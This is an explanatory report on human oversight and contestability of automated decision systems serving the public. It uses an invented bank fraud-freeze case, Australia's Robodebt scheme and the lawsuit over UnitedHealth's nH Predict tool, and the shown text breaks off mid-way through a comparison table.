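# Human control of AI systems that deal with the public: cases from welfare, insurance, customer service and transport

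## What it means to control an AI system that serves the public

Companies and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer customers, assess claims, suspend accounts and drive cars on public roads. For humans to control such a system, the organisation that runs it needs ways to limit, watch, correct and stop it, and a person it harms needs a way to reach someone who can put the harm right. Researchers, regulators and companies use terms loosely when they discuss these needs, but one ordinary case is enough to clarify most of the terms.

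In an invented case, a client pays a self-employed plasterer £6,200 on a Thursday evening, about three times his usual fee, and the plasterer sends half of it to a supplier he has never paid before. His bank's fraud-detection system puts the probability of fraud at 93 per cent. The bank has set the system to freeze any account that scores above 90, so it freezes his within seconds, with no employee involved. On Friday his rent payment fails. He complains through the bank's app to a chatbot, which explains in general terms why banks freeze accounts and closes the conversation when he stops typing. On Monday he gets through to a call-centre employee who can see the freeze but is not allowed to lift it. The fraud team can lift it but takes no calls from the public. Eleven days after the freeze, a fraud analyst opens the file, reads the plasterer's invoice and releases the money.

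The bank is the *operator*, the company or agency that puts an AI system to use and is responsible for it (EU law says "deployer"). The firm that built the fraud system is the *provider*. The freeze was a *solely automated decision*, which in data protection law means a decision without meaningful human involvement. When the analyst released the money, she performed an *override*, replacing the system's output with a different decision. A *handoff* is the transfer of a customer or case from the automated system to a person, and the chatbot never made one. The bank may count that conversation as a success, because its *containment rate*, the share of customer contacts that end without reaching a human, goes up whether or not anyone solved the problem.

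Bank customers had this problem well before the current generation of AI. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer finance, warned in *Chatbots in consumer finance* of harm to people who cannot get support for their particular problem. Consumer Finance Monitor's *New CFPB report highlights concerns with growing use of chatbots* (2023) reports that the bureau called the worst version a "doom loop" of jargon with no way to reach a human representative. The bureau found that older customers and those whose first language is not English may be among those who get stuck, according to PBS's *Customer service chatbots used by banks raises concerns for consumer watchdog*.

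### The bank's control and the customer's remedy

*Controllability* is the operator's practical ability to limit, watch, override, stop and correct a system in use. *Contestability* is the affected person's ability to challenge a decision and have someone with authority change it. Either can exist without the other, but people confuse them because both seem to mean having a human nearby.

The plasterer's bank may have excellent control of its system. Its fraud team can raise the threshold, lift any freeze and switch the model off in a minute. But this does not help a customer who can reach only a chatbot and an employee with no permission to lift the freeze. A second bank might answer every complaint within a day and release any account whose owner produces an invoice. However, the provider runs this bank's model, changes it without notice and will not explain it, and nobody at the bank can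 adjust the threshold. Customers get their accounts back, but the system freezes the same people's accounts again the next month.

Contesting a decision also differs from adapting to it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contestability from what computer scientists call recourse. Recourse means showing a person how to get a better decision next time, for instance by warning the bank before a large payment, on the assumption that the original decision was correct. Contestability is based on the possibility that it was wrong.

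Their formal version shows why "the system worked as designed" is a poor answer to a complaint. The system estimates the probability of fraud from the data on file and freezes the account if the estimate exceeds a threshold τ, here 0.9. The freeze is *epistemically* incorrect if the true probability, given the person's true data, does not exceed τ. It is *normatively* incorrect if the person has committed no fraud. The plasterer's freeze can be epistemically correct but normatively incorrect. Perhaps 93 of every 100 accounts with his pattern belong to fraudsters. He is one of the other seven, so the bank's own principle of freezing fraudsters' accounts requires it to unfreeze his.

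Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a decision-maker's own standards oblige it to reverse a decision when faced with any of three kinds of evidence: a wrong entry in the data, a decisive fact the system did not consider, or conflicting predictions from other equally well-supported models. The plasterer has the second kind, his invoice, but he cannot know what is in the bank's file on him or how another model would have scored him unless the bank tells him.

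Other writers define contestability differently. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines it as providing information on which a person can base a demand to revoke a decision. That information need only show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to trigger a review. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) defines it more widely, allowing the operator's own staff and third parties to contest decisions too. Information alone would have done little for the plasterer, who had his invoice on the Friday but nobody to show it to. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) comes closer to addressing his problem, calling for a channel that people can find and use, an impartial reviewer with guaranteed access to the record, a prompt answer, and a remedy.

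### The operator's means of control

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, treat controllability as a property of the AI system, which must stay reliably interruptible, overridable, redirectable and constrainable while it runs. An operator also needs staff who are allowed to use those controls. A bank has no control over its system on a Saturday if nobody on shift may press the stop button, even if the button works.

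Control begins before the system acts, with limits on what it may do. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such limits should contain for AI agents, which carry out long tasks without asking permission at each step. They should cover the purposes of the job, what the agent may do, the wider considerations that apply when the rules don't cover a situation, and the triggers at which the agent must hand back to a person. The plasterer's bank could let its system block transfers to new payees but never rent payments, make every freeze lapse after 24 hours unless an analyst confirms it, and have the chatbot hand customers over to a person when they dispute a freeze.

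Limits take little staff time once they are in place, but setting them requires foresight and enough authority over the provider to have them built in. They also need regular revision, because a system's decisions can each stay within the limits and still have a bad result when taken together. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal has a good reason, but over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students, who tend to ask at short notice, and the head would be dismayed to learn this.

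Somebody has to monitor the system, and the figures an operator already collects may not show the harm it does. A high containment rate can mean that the chatbot solves problems or that customers give up. The *overturn rate*, the share of appealed decisions that a reviewer reverses, is a better signal, but it covers only the people who appealed. To learn how often its system freezes honest customers' accounts, a bank would have to have analysts investigate a random sample of freezes, whether or not the customers complained. That takes staff time, which the bank probably bought the system to save.

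To override a single decision, a person needs authority over it, access to the facts and time to weigh them. The call-centre employee had some of the facts but no authority. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) use the term "pseudo-options" for interventions that only seem to make a difference, such as pressing a broken stop button or intervening in a workplace that ignores the human's actions by default. They also suggest that people may leave a wrong output alone if they must file a report whenever they overrule the system and fear they cannot justify themselves.

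If the errors continue, the operator has to stop the system or go back to an earlier version, which is possible only if someone has kept that version. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an AI agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with. It recommends graduated steps, from slowing the agent down to shutting it off, and leaves each operator to decide what should trigger them.

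Control requires a fallback as well as a way to switch the system off, and the fallback is harder to provide. The ISO/IEC (2024) technical specification on controllability covers the transfer of control and the resources it takes. A bank that has let its fraud analysts go can still switch the system off, but no manager will want to, because either fraud would go unchecked or every suspicious payment would have to wait.

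Stopping the system also does not undo the harm to people whose accounts it has already frozen. Repair means finding everyone affected by the same error, reversing those decisions and putting right the consequences, such as a failed rent payment, a late fee or a mark on a credit record. This requires logs that link each decision to the data and model version behind it, as well as money, staff and someone senior enough to admit the error for a whole group of customers instead of one complainant at a time. Firms can also dispute who is responsible for the repair. The *Singapore Consensus* assigns the job of undoing an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment in which it runs, which may be the operator, the platform provider or both.

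### In the loop and on the loop

Organisations often answer worries about control by saying that there is a human in the loop. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the phrase covers both a worker who labels examples for a learning system and a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. They replace the idea of a loop with a causal test of whether the process produces a decision if the person does nothing.

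A person is *in the loop* if no decision takes effect until that person has acted. This role is constitutive, and Baum and Laux compare it to a gate. A person is *on the loop* if the system acts by default and the person can step in to prevent or change the result. This role is corrective, and they compare it to a switch. An older, influential scale of automation treats this difference as just one more step. At its level 5, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6, it does so unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. If the human is away from the desk, the suggestion is therefore carried out only at level 6.

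The answer depends on the decision. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. At the plasterer's bank, the system freezes accounts without human approval, but an analyst must approve every release. The bank could truthfully tell a regulator that its process for frozen accounts has a human in the loop, even though the human is involved only in releasing them.

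Control also differs in when the person acts. A person on the loop may watch live and step in before a decision takes effect, which Baum and Laux call synchronous control. Asynchronous control means reviewing the logs afterwards and adjusting the system, and anticipatory control means setting limits beforehand and revising them with experience. Only synchronous control can change the decision at hand. A weekly audit at the bank, for example, might protect later customers in the plasterer's position.

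Neither position guarantees that the person in it thinks about the decisions. An analyst who must click "approve" before each freeze is a gate even if she approves 400 of them in a morning, but Baum and Laux don't count this as oversight. *Human oversight* means that people have the job of watching a running system and are able to change or stop what it does. Baum and Laux class it as work done on the loop, and they add that the overseer must be prepared for it and able to reduce the risks substantially. A well-run switch can therefore protect people better than a perfunctory gate, which affects how one reads the EU's legal duties of oversight.

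In practice one person often holds both positions. The analyst who approves the freezes is the obvious person to notice that the system has begun to go wrong, but she is badly placed to do so because she has repeatedly agreed with it. Baum and Laux suggest a second overseer, independent of her, who looks at the overall pattern, and software that shows her where her judgment departs from independent benchmarks. They concede that neither measure removes the tension.

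### When oversight works

The fullest recent attempt to say what an overseer needs is *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and its output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to assign people to the role and train them for it.

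The framework sets three conditions for monitoring. The relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. It sets two more for intervention. The overseer must be able to act, which takes permission, skill, willingness and coordination with colleagues, and a suitable action must be feasible in the circumstances without taking too much time or money.

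For eleven days, neither employee at the bank met all of these conditions. The call-centre employee noticed the freeze and could gather from the plasterer's story that it was probably a mistake, but she didn't have permission to lift it. The analyst had permission but didn't look at the invoice during that time. Adding a third employee in either job would have changed nothing.

Gaube and colleagues also argue that one layer of overseers is often too few. In one of their worked examples, an AI system scores job applicants from 0 to 100 using recorded video interviews. Poor sound makes its transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. A hiring manager sees warnings about sound quality and transcription errors, and can disregard an individual applicant's score. A technician tracks the scores of whole groups over time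 and can stop the scoring. Compliance officers judge whether the problems that reach them amount to unfairness, and can also stop the scoring. The example needs more than one overseer because the manager cannot see a pattern across thousands of applicants and the technician does not look at individual interviews. Writing the arrangement down also revealed a risk that each of the two official overseers would leave the problem to the other.

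The evidence for this framework is modest. Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that filling it in revealed overlooked risks. They did not test whether organisations that use it harm fewer people. The framework is also written from the operator's side, where a complaint is one more signal about the system, so a bank could meet all five conditions without giving its customers a number to call.

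The earlier account by Sterz and colleagues, on which the framework builds, covers the overseer's state of mind in more detail. Under this account, an overseer needs causal power, knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Watching a fleet of driverless cars may be too uneventful for any normal person to stay attentive. A manager whose job is to invite only the best-rated candidates has a motive not to look for unfair ratings. Overseers may also show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues note that this bias is more likely with a reliable system, because it is then rational to direct attention elsewhere. An operator therefore cannot assume that a better system will be easier to oversee.

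### Meaningful human control, and who takes the blame

Most of this work borrows from an older debate about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments called for "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

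A system satisfies the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its behaviour would have been different if the reasons or facts had been. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error. It relied on snow in the background, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The freeze on the plasterer's account may be a mistake of the same kind. The bank freezes accounts because of fraud, but its system responds to irregular income, which plasterers have as well as fraudsters.

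Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects. The idea is modelled on the drunk driver, who is responsible for a crash even though he was incapable at the time, because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. The condition can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The provider's engineers and the bank's fraud managers could fail in the same way, leaving no one who both understands the system's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

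The theory does not specify whose reasons should count, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while it serves bad ends. A bank that knowingly tolerates wrongful freezes because they cost it little may have its system under control in this sense, and better control by the bank would not help its customers.

When nobody satisfies the tracing condition, someone still gets blamed. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* observes that people can lose the ability to steer a system while still being technically in the loop or legally liable for it. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor oversight creates an illusion of control and makes scapegoats of individual overseers. They cite M. C. Elish, who in 2019 called such people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that takes the force of a collision.

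*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes how responsibility has fallen on the person nearest the problem, rather than on whoever had control, when that person lacked the authority, information, tools or time to act. At the bank, the nearest person is the employee who answered the phone. By the reasoning of Sterz and colleagues, she cannot be morally responsible for the length of the freeze because she had no causal power over it. The bank can either assign responsibility to the people who have the controls or give her access to them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also proposes an easy check: asking the people involved when they believe a human has to approve an action. If their answers differ, they have no shared understanding of who is responsible.

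### Five questions for every case

An organisation can satisfy most of these definitions on paper. The following questions are about what happened to a particular decision, and they apply to welfare agencies and driverless taxi fleets as well as banks.

1. **Who could see the error?** The answer should name a role and the information in front of it at the time. At the bank, the call-centre employee could see the freeze and hear the explanation, and the fraud team could have seen the invoice had anyone passed it on.
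2. **Who could override it?** This means permission to change the single decision, and time to use that permission. Only the fraud analysts had it.
3. **Who could stop the system?** Someone must have had the power to halt or roll back the whole system, with a fallback that made doing so bearable. The bank's fraud team could switch the model off, though one customer's complaint would never have led it to.
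4. **Could the affected person reach someone with authority?** A chatbot does not count, and neither does an employee who can only sympathise. The plasterer reached two points of contact in four days, and neither could release his money.
5. **How long did correction take?** The clock runs from the harm to the point at which the person has back what they lost. The plasterer waited eleven days for his money, and the bank has yet to do anything about the failed rent payment.

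## Robodebt: automated welfare debts in Australia

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to claim money back from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients. Many of them owed nothing, and the method behind the claims was unlawful. The Department of Human Services (DHS), since renamed Services Australia, ran the scheme and pays benefits under the name Centrelink. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare policy. In its account for staff, Services Australia traces the scheme to a pilot in early 2015 and lists several official names for it, including the Online Compliance Intervention.

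Robodebt used a fixed rule, not machine learning. A computer matched two sets of government records and did a division sum where they differed. DHS could explain the rule in a sentence and could have switched it off at any time, so in the narrow technical sense it had more control than most operators of AI systems have. The harm came from the arrangements around the rule, such as who had to prove what and what happened after a successful appeal, and an operator can make the same arrangements around a neural network.

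The case is also unusually well documented. From August 2022, the former judge Catherine Holmes led a royal commission into the scheme. Royal commissions are Australia's highest form of public inquiry and can compel witnesses to testify and produce documents. Its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) runs to almost 1,000 pages and contains 57 recommendations.

### How income averaging produced false debts

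Australian benefits depend on the recipient's earnings in each fortnight, so recipients regularly declared their earnings to the Department of Human Services (DHS). Employers reported annually to the Australian Taxation Office (ATO), giving each employee's total earnings and period of employment. DHS compared the two sets of figures. For the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13 alone, it had 866,857 possible overpayments to pursue, according to passages of the Commission's report collected in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. DHS told each person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, could not explain it or agreed with the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the employment period and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

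Suppose a woman earns $26,000 (all sums here are in Australian dollars) between July and December, or $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June, truthfully declaring no income. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. DHS pays her 13 × $500 = $6,500, and she is entitled to all of it.

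Her employer, however, has given the whole financial year, July to June, as the period of employment. Averaging spreads her $26,000 over 26 fortnights, giving $1,000 for each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. On an income of $1,000 her benefit would fall by 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450, so she appears to have received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of $5,850. A 10 per cent penalty, which DHS called a recovery fee, brings it to $6,435, almost everything she received. Averaging also halves her apparent income from July to December, but this doesn't help her because she claimed nothing in those months.

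If the employer had given the right dates, the same sum would have produced $2,000 for each of the first 13 fortnights, nothing afterwards, and no debt. Averaging also works for people who earn the same amount all year, but it fails when the dates are wrong or the pay is uneven. According to an article on Austaxpolicy, this particularly affects students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed DSS data for the Commission, warned about averaging in 2017. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* quotes his reaction at the time: "they can't possibly have done that".

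DHS had its own warning from the pilot. The Commission calculated that, if the full scheme repeated the pilot's results, 60 per cent of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging.

### What changed when officers stopped checking

DHS had run a data-matching system nationally since 2004. It identified about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and compliance officers investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. An officer examined the file, dealt with the recipient and could use legal powers to get information from the employer. Officers sometimes averaged a person's income, but only in limited circumstances, and often with the recipient's agreement that the average matched what they had earned.

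Under Robodebt, DHS aimed to run most cases entirely online, with as little staff work as possible. It accepted the ATO figure unless the recipient disproved it. Baum and Laux ask what happens if a person does nothing. Under the old system there was no debt unless an officer acted, whereas Robodebt created a debt unless the recipient acted. Recipients had to find evidence of earnings from as long as five years earlier, which nobody had told them they would need. Some debts went back further than the period for which the ATO asks people to keep records.

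People who received debt letters found it hard to get help. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that gave no phone number and no reasons, and a requirement to submit payslips online. People could not resolve their cases by phone or in person, and some of the staff they dealt with were untrained and on short-term contracts. According to the legal magazine LSJ, before Christmas 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, about as many cases as its officers had once investigated in a year.

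Staff who could see the errors often could not correct them. In January 2017 a long-serving Centrelink employee told a journalist that the system was producing incorrect debts. Alan Tudge, the responsible minister, received a summary of the complaint, which listed income counted twice, wrongly calculated benefits and penalties charged where none applied. According to the summary, officers were also "not allowed to check the results" against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided. Within 15 minutes of hearing that the employee had approached the journalist, Tudge had dictated a response that did not address the incorrect debts. The Department of Human Services (DHS) publicly dismissed the claims but recognised that it needed to introduce a manual check, which the Royal Commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the claims were right.

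DHS also automated much of the collection. Recipients still on benefits had 28 days after the debt notice to agree to a repayment plan. After that, DHS automatically withheld part of their payments. It used debt collectors to pursue former recipients who did not respond. It could also take their tax refunds or savings by sending the ATO or a bank a garnishee notice, which orders a third party to hand over a debtor's money. Its systems generated the vast majority of these notices automatically. Some people also faced the threat of an order barring them from leaving the country.

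### The government's defence

The government said the scheme would "detect, investigate and deter suspected welfare fraud and non-compliance" (The New Daily, 2023), and it expected to save billions of dollars. Some recipients did fail to report their income as required, and DHS had been leaving more than nine in ten discrepancies unexamined because manual investigation cost too much. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, again questioned the legality of averaging in 2018, officials replied that it was the best available evidence and that they used it only when the customer had not taken the opportunity to provide information.

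The Commission rejected this reasoning. A discrepancy between two records does not show that anyone was overpaid, and an annual average cannot show what a person earned in a particular fortnight. A recipient's silence does not supply the missing evidence. DHS had even less basis for the penalty, which required evidence that the person had broken the law by failing to report a change in income. DHS inferred that failure from the average itself. The Commission also thought that officers had probably already recovered most of the overpaid money by reviewing about 20,000 files for each year.

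The claim about the best available evidence is weak because employers' payroll records were better evidence, and DHS had for years used its legal power to request them. Using an average was cheaper, but the savings were modest. By September 2019 the agency had spent $606 million to recover $785 million, and the government later had to refund most of what it had collected.

### Successful appeals that left the rule in place

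After an internal review by DHS, recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), an independent body that heard welfare cases for free and could replace the department's decision with its own. In 2017 the AAT found that the department could not legally enforce debts of this kind, and its members continued to set them aside. The exhibits published by the Robodebt Royal Commission (2023) include a message whose sender mentioned a third such case in the subject line and added "now there's a fourth!"

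Each decision resolved only the case before the tribunal. If the woman in the example had appealed and won, DHS would have cancelled her $5,850 debt, but its system would have kept dividing other people's annual pay by 26. To correct the rule, someone had to notice that the tribunal's reasoning applied to every debt based on averaging, and someone with enough authority had to suspend averaging. Staff would then have had to find the people who had already paid, including those who, like most people, never appealed.

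The Commission found that neither of the two departments had a system for reviewing AAT decisions, tracking the legal principles in them or bringing significant cases to senior officers. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at DHS, admitted to the Commission that she had never read the significant 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

If the government thought the tribunal was wrong, it could have appealed to a court, which would have settled whether averaging was lawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the Federal Court's finding in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021) that the hardship could have been avoided if the government had either heeded the tribunal or appealed. But an appeal would have put the whole scheme at risk, while accepting a defeat meant losing only one debt. An operator in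 that position can have a fair appeals process and still lose very little when its decisions are wrong.

The Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after DHS claimed debts from them. Some of these deaths may have led to an internal review of the person's case, but none led either department to substantially review how it raised debts.

### Legal advice and the Ombudsman's inquiry

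Officials had reason to doubt the scheme before it began. The Department of Social Services (DSS) had legal advice from 2014 that the proposal did not comply with the legislation. The version that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 left out explicit reference to averaging and included a promise of "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled DSS officers while they prepared the submission.

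In early 2017, after widespread public criticism, the Ombudsman opened an inquiry that might have corrected the rule. The Commission found that DSS concealed critical information, including the 2014 advice, and presented the scheme as lawful, while DHS avoided inconvenient requests. The NACC later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

The Ombudsman's April 2017 report recommended clearer letters, a warning that averaged figures might be less accurate, and more help for people gathering evidence. It also recommended that DHS reassess debts and evaluate the scheme before expanding it. Better letters would have made it easier to disprove a debt, but recipients still had to do so. The Ombudsman's review could not make up for DHS hiding its legal advice, and averaging continued for another two and a half years.

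### The end of averaging and the cost of repair

In November 2019, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a Federal Court challenge to the rule, the government agreed to orders that the debt calculation was unlawful. It announced the same month that it would stop claiming debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020 it decided to reduce every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, according to the summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Some people with these debts may have been overpaid, but averaging could not show which ones.

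The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. Counts of everyone affected vary. In 2023 the minister Bill Shorten put the number at 433,000, while the government referred to more than 500,000 victims in its statement on the Prime Minister of Australia's web page *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

Repayment did not compensate people for years of debt and distress. The government settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, and the settlement included $112 million in compensation. After the Commission uncovered new evidence, lawyers went back to court for more compensation. On 23 June 2026 Justice Jonathan Beach approved a further $548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Of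 this, $475 million is for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of $3,800 each. SBS put the total cost of the scheme to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

Parliament passed a law in September 2026 to protect these payments (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). Without it, compensation for wrongful welfare debts could have counted as income and reduced claimants' current benefits. AAP News reported that claimants should receive the money before the end of 2026 (*Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). The company that funded the litigation has appealed over its own share (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026). Someone whom DHS wrongly pursued in 2016 would therefore have waited about four years for a refund and ten for compensation.

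### Sanctions on officials

The Commission referred 16 public servants for possible breaches of their code of conduct. The investigations ended in September 2024 with fines and demotions, but no one lost their job. Kathryn Campbell, who had headed DHS when the scheme began, had already resigned from a later government post.

The Commission also referred six people to the NACC, including Campbell and the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to cabinet as social services minister. The NACC at first declined to investigate. It reversed that decision in 2025 after its inspector found that its head should have stepped aside because of a close association with one of the six. In March 2026 the NACC found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions made during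 its investigation cannot be used as evidence in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

The two inquiries disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission found that he had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why DHS no longer thought the scheme needed new legislation. The NACC concluded that he had relied on his department's advice and had not breached his duties of honesty and good faith. If the NACC is right, a minister can approve an unlawful automated scheme without personal wrongdoing when his officials conceal the problem. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, that is a failure of tracing, because the minister with the authority to approve the scheme lacked his officials' knowledge of the problem.

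### Reforms since 2023

The Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated government services. Agencies would have to give people a clear path to review, explain in plain language on their websites how the automation works, and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Such experts might have caught Robodebt early, since anyone who knew social security law could have seen the flaw in the division sum. The Commission also recommended considering a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Services Australia reports that the government has accepted, or accepted in principle, all 56 recommendations covered by its response, although accepting a recommendation to "consider" a law does not commit the government to passing one.

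Other recommendations addressed the problem that a single appeal could succeed without changing the rule. They called for Services Australia to identify AAT cases that raised significant legal issues and bring them to senior officers, and for the tribunal system to publish important first-instance welfare decisions so that other recipients could use them. A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the AAT on 14 October 2024. It has a panel for significant and emerging issues, but the law restricts access to that panel in welfare cases. According to the Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper*, DSS does not take part in the first round of welfare appeals, where the applicant is usually the only party present. The council, which advises on the system of administrative review, began examining these arrangements in 2025.

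Agencies also need their own routines for learning from appeals, which a new tribunal cannot provide. When the Ombudsman examined four agencies in 2024, only two, not including Services Australia, could point to an agency-wide approach to learning from tribunal decisions. The Ombudsman recommended that every agency report its overturn rate and the themes of tribunal decisions to senior executives each quarter, and use them to set priorities for improvement.

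In August 2024 the AAT cast doubt on how DSS was recalculating debts affected by income apportionment, a practice separate from Robodebt that allocated a person's pay to benefit periods. Two months later DSS announced that it would review those debts using its own interpretation of the law, not the tribunal's. Unlike in 2017, senior officials knew about the ruling and stated their disagreement publicly, so other recipients could at least see that the legal question was open.

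## UnitedHealth's nH Predict: predicted recovery times and denied care

Robodebt created debts that no official had approved. By contrast, UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the US, says that a doctor makes every decision to stop paying for a patient's nursing care on medical grounds. A lawsuit in Minnesota alleges that the company instead uses a prediction tool called nH Predict to do the doctors' job.

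The patients are insured through Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run. Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. The insurers work under contract with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. Medicare Advantage covers 30.8 million people, just over half of those eligible, according to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer makes more money when members use less care. Congress wanted insurers to control costs, and CMS allows them to refuse care that is not medically necessary.

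The dispute is about post-acute care, which people receive after a hospital stay for a serious illness or injury. They may get it in a skilled nursing facility, a rehabilitation hospital or at home. This care is expensive, and the hard question is usually when it should end.

### From a predicted stay to a denial letter

naviHealth, a company that manages post-acute care for insurers, began working for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019. A UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in 2020, so the operator and the provider of nH Predict now belong to the same group. The tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of about six million earlier patients. It then estimates how long the patient will stay in a nursing facility, how much therapy and help at home they will need, how far they will recover, and how likely they are to return to hospital.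 UnitedHealth's health services division, Optum, has pointed out that this is not generative AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, then follows the patient's progress and uses the prediction to help choose when to review whether the stay is still necessary. Coordinators can approve more days but cannot deny them. If they cannot establish that a stay is necessary, they refer the case to a medical director, who is a physician. The medical director applies Medicare's criteria, which require that the patient needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation and can, in practice, get it only as an inpatient. naviHealth has about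 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

If the medical director refuses, the nursing facility gives the patient a notice that coverage is ending. The patient gets a detailed explanation only after appealing. The appeal goes to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that can reinstate the coverage. A patient who loses can ask the same body to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative law judge and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council. The first stages take days, but reaching the Appeals Council can take years.

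Glennette Kell, one of the plaintiffs, went through the early stages of appeal several times in 2023. By her account, she had emergency surgery after a fall, and her doctor referred her for about three months of nursing care with her leg immobilised by a metal frame. Two weeks into her stay, UnitedHealth told her that coverage would end in two days. She appealed, and the independent reviewer reinstated it on 27 September. The day before, UnitedHealth had sent a second denial for the period that followed. The reviewer upheld this denial, first on appeal and then on reconsideration. Kell still could not walk, and she paid about $10,000 to stay. She says that after each denial she asked which doctor had made the decision, and that UnitedHealth refused to tell her.

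Even a quick, successful appeal can come too late. Darlene Buckner, another plaintiff, had triple bypass surgery, and UnitedHealth refused to authorise any inpatient care afterwards. A hospital case worker appealed and won within a day, but Buckner had already gone home. She then needed a new referral from her own doctor, so she wasn't admitted until five days after she left hospital. She alleges that her condition deteriorated in the meantime.

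### Two accounts of who decides

No court has yet tested the plaintiffs' allegations or the company's denials. Their filings differ on these points:

| | The plaintiffs allege | UnitedHealth says |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose of the prediction** | It fixes the date on which payment stops, whatever the patient's condition | It helps patients, families and staff plan for discharge, and helps coordinators schedule reviews |
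| **Who denies care** | The tool does, in effect, because nobody carries out a real individual review | Only medical directors do, case by case, without relying on the tool |
| **Freedom of staff** | Managers set a target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days, and disciplined or dismissed staff who deviated | Coordinators use their own clinical judgment to set review dates |
| **Requests for admission** | UnitedHealth uses the tool to refuse them | Medical directors never relied on it to refuse them, and coordinators stopped using it for them in May 2023 |

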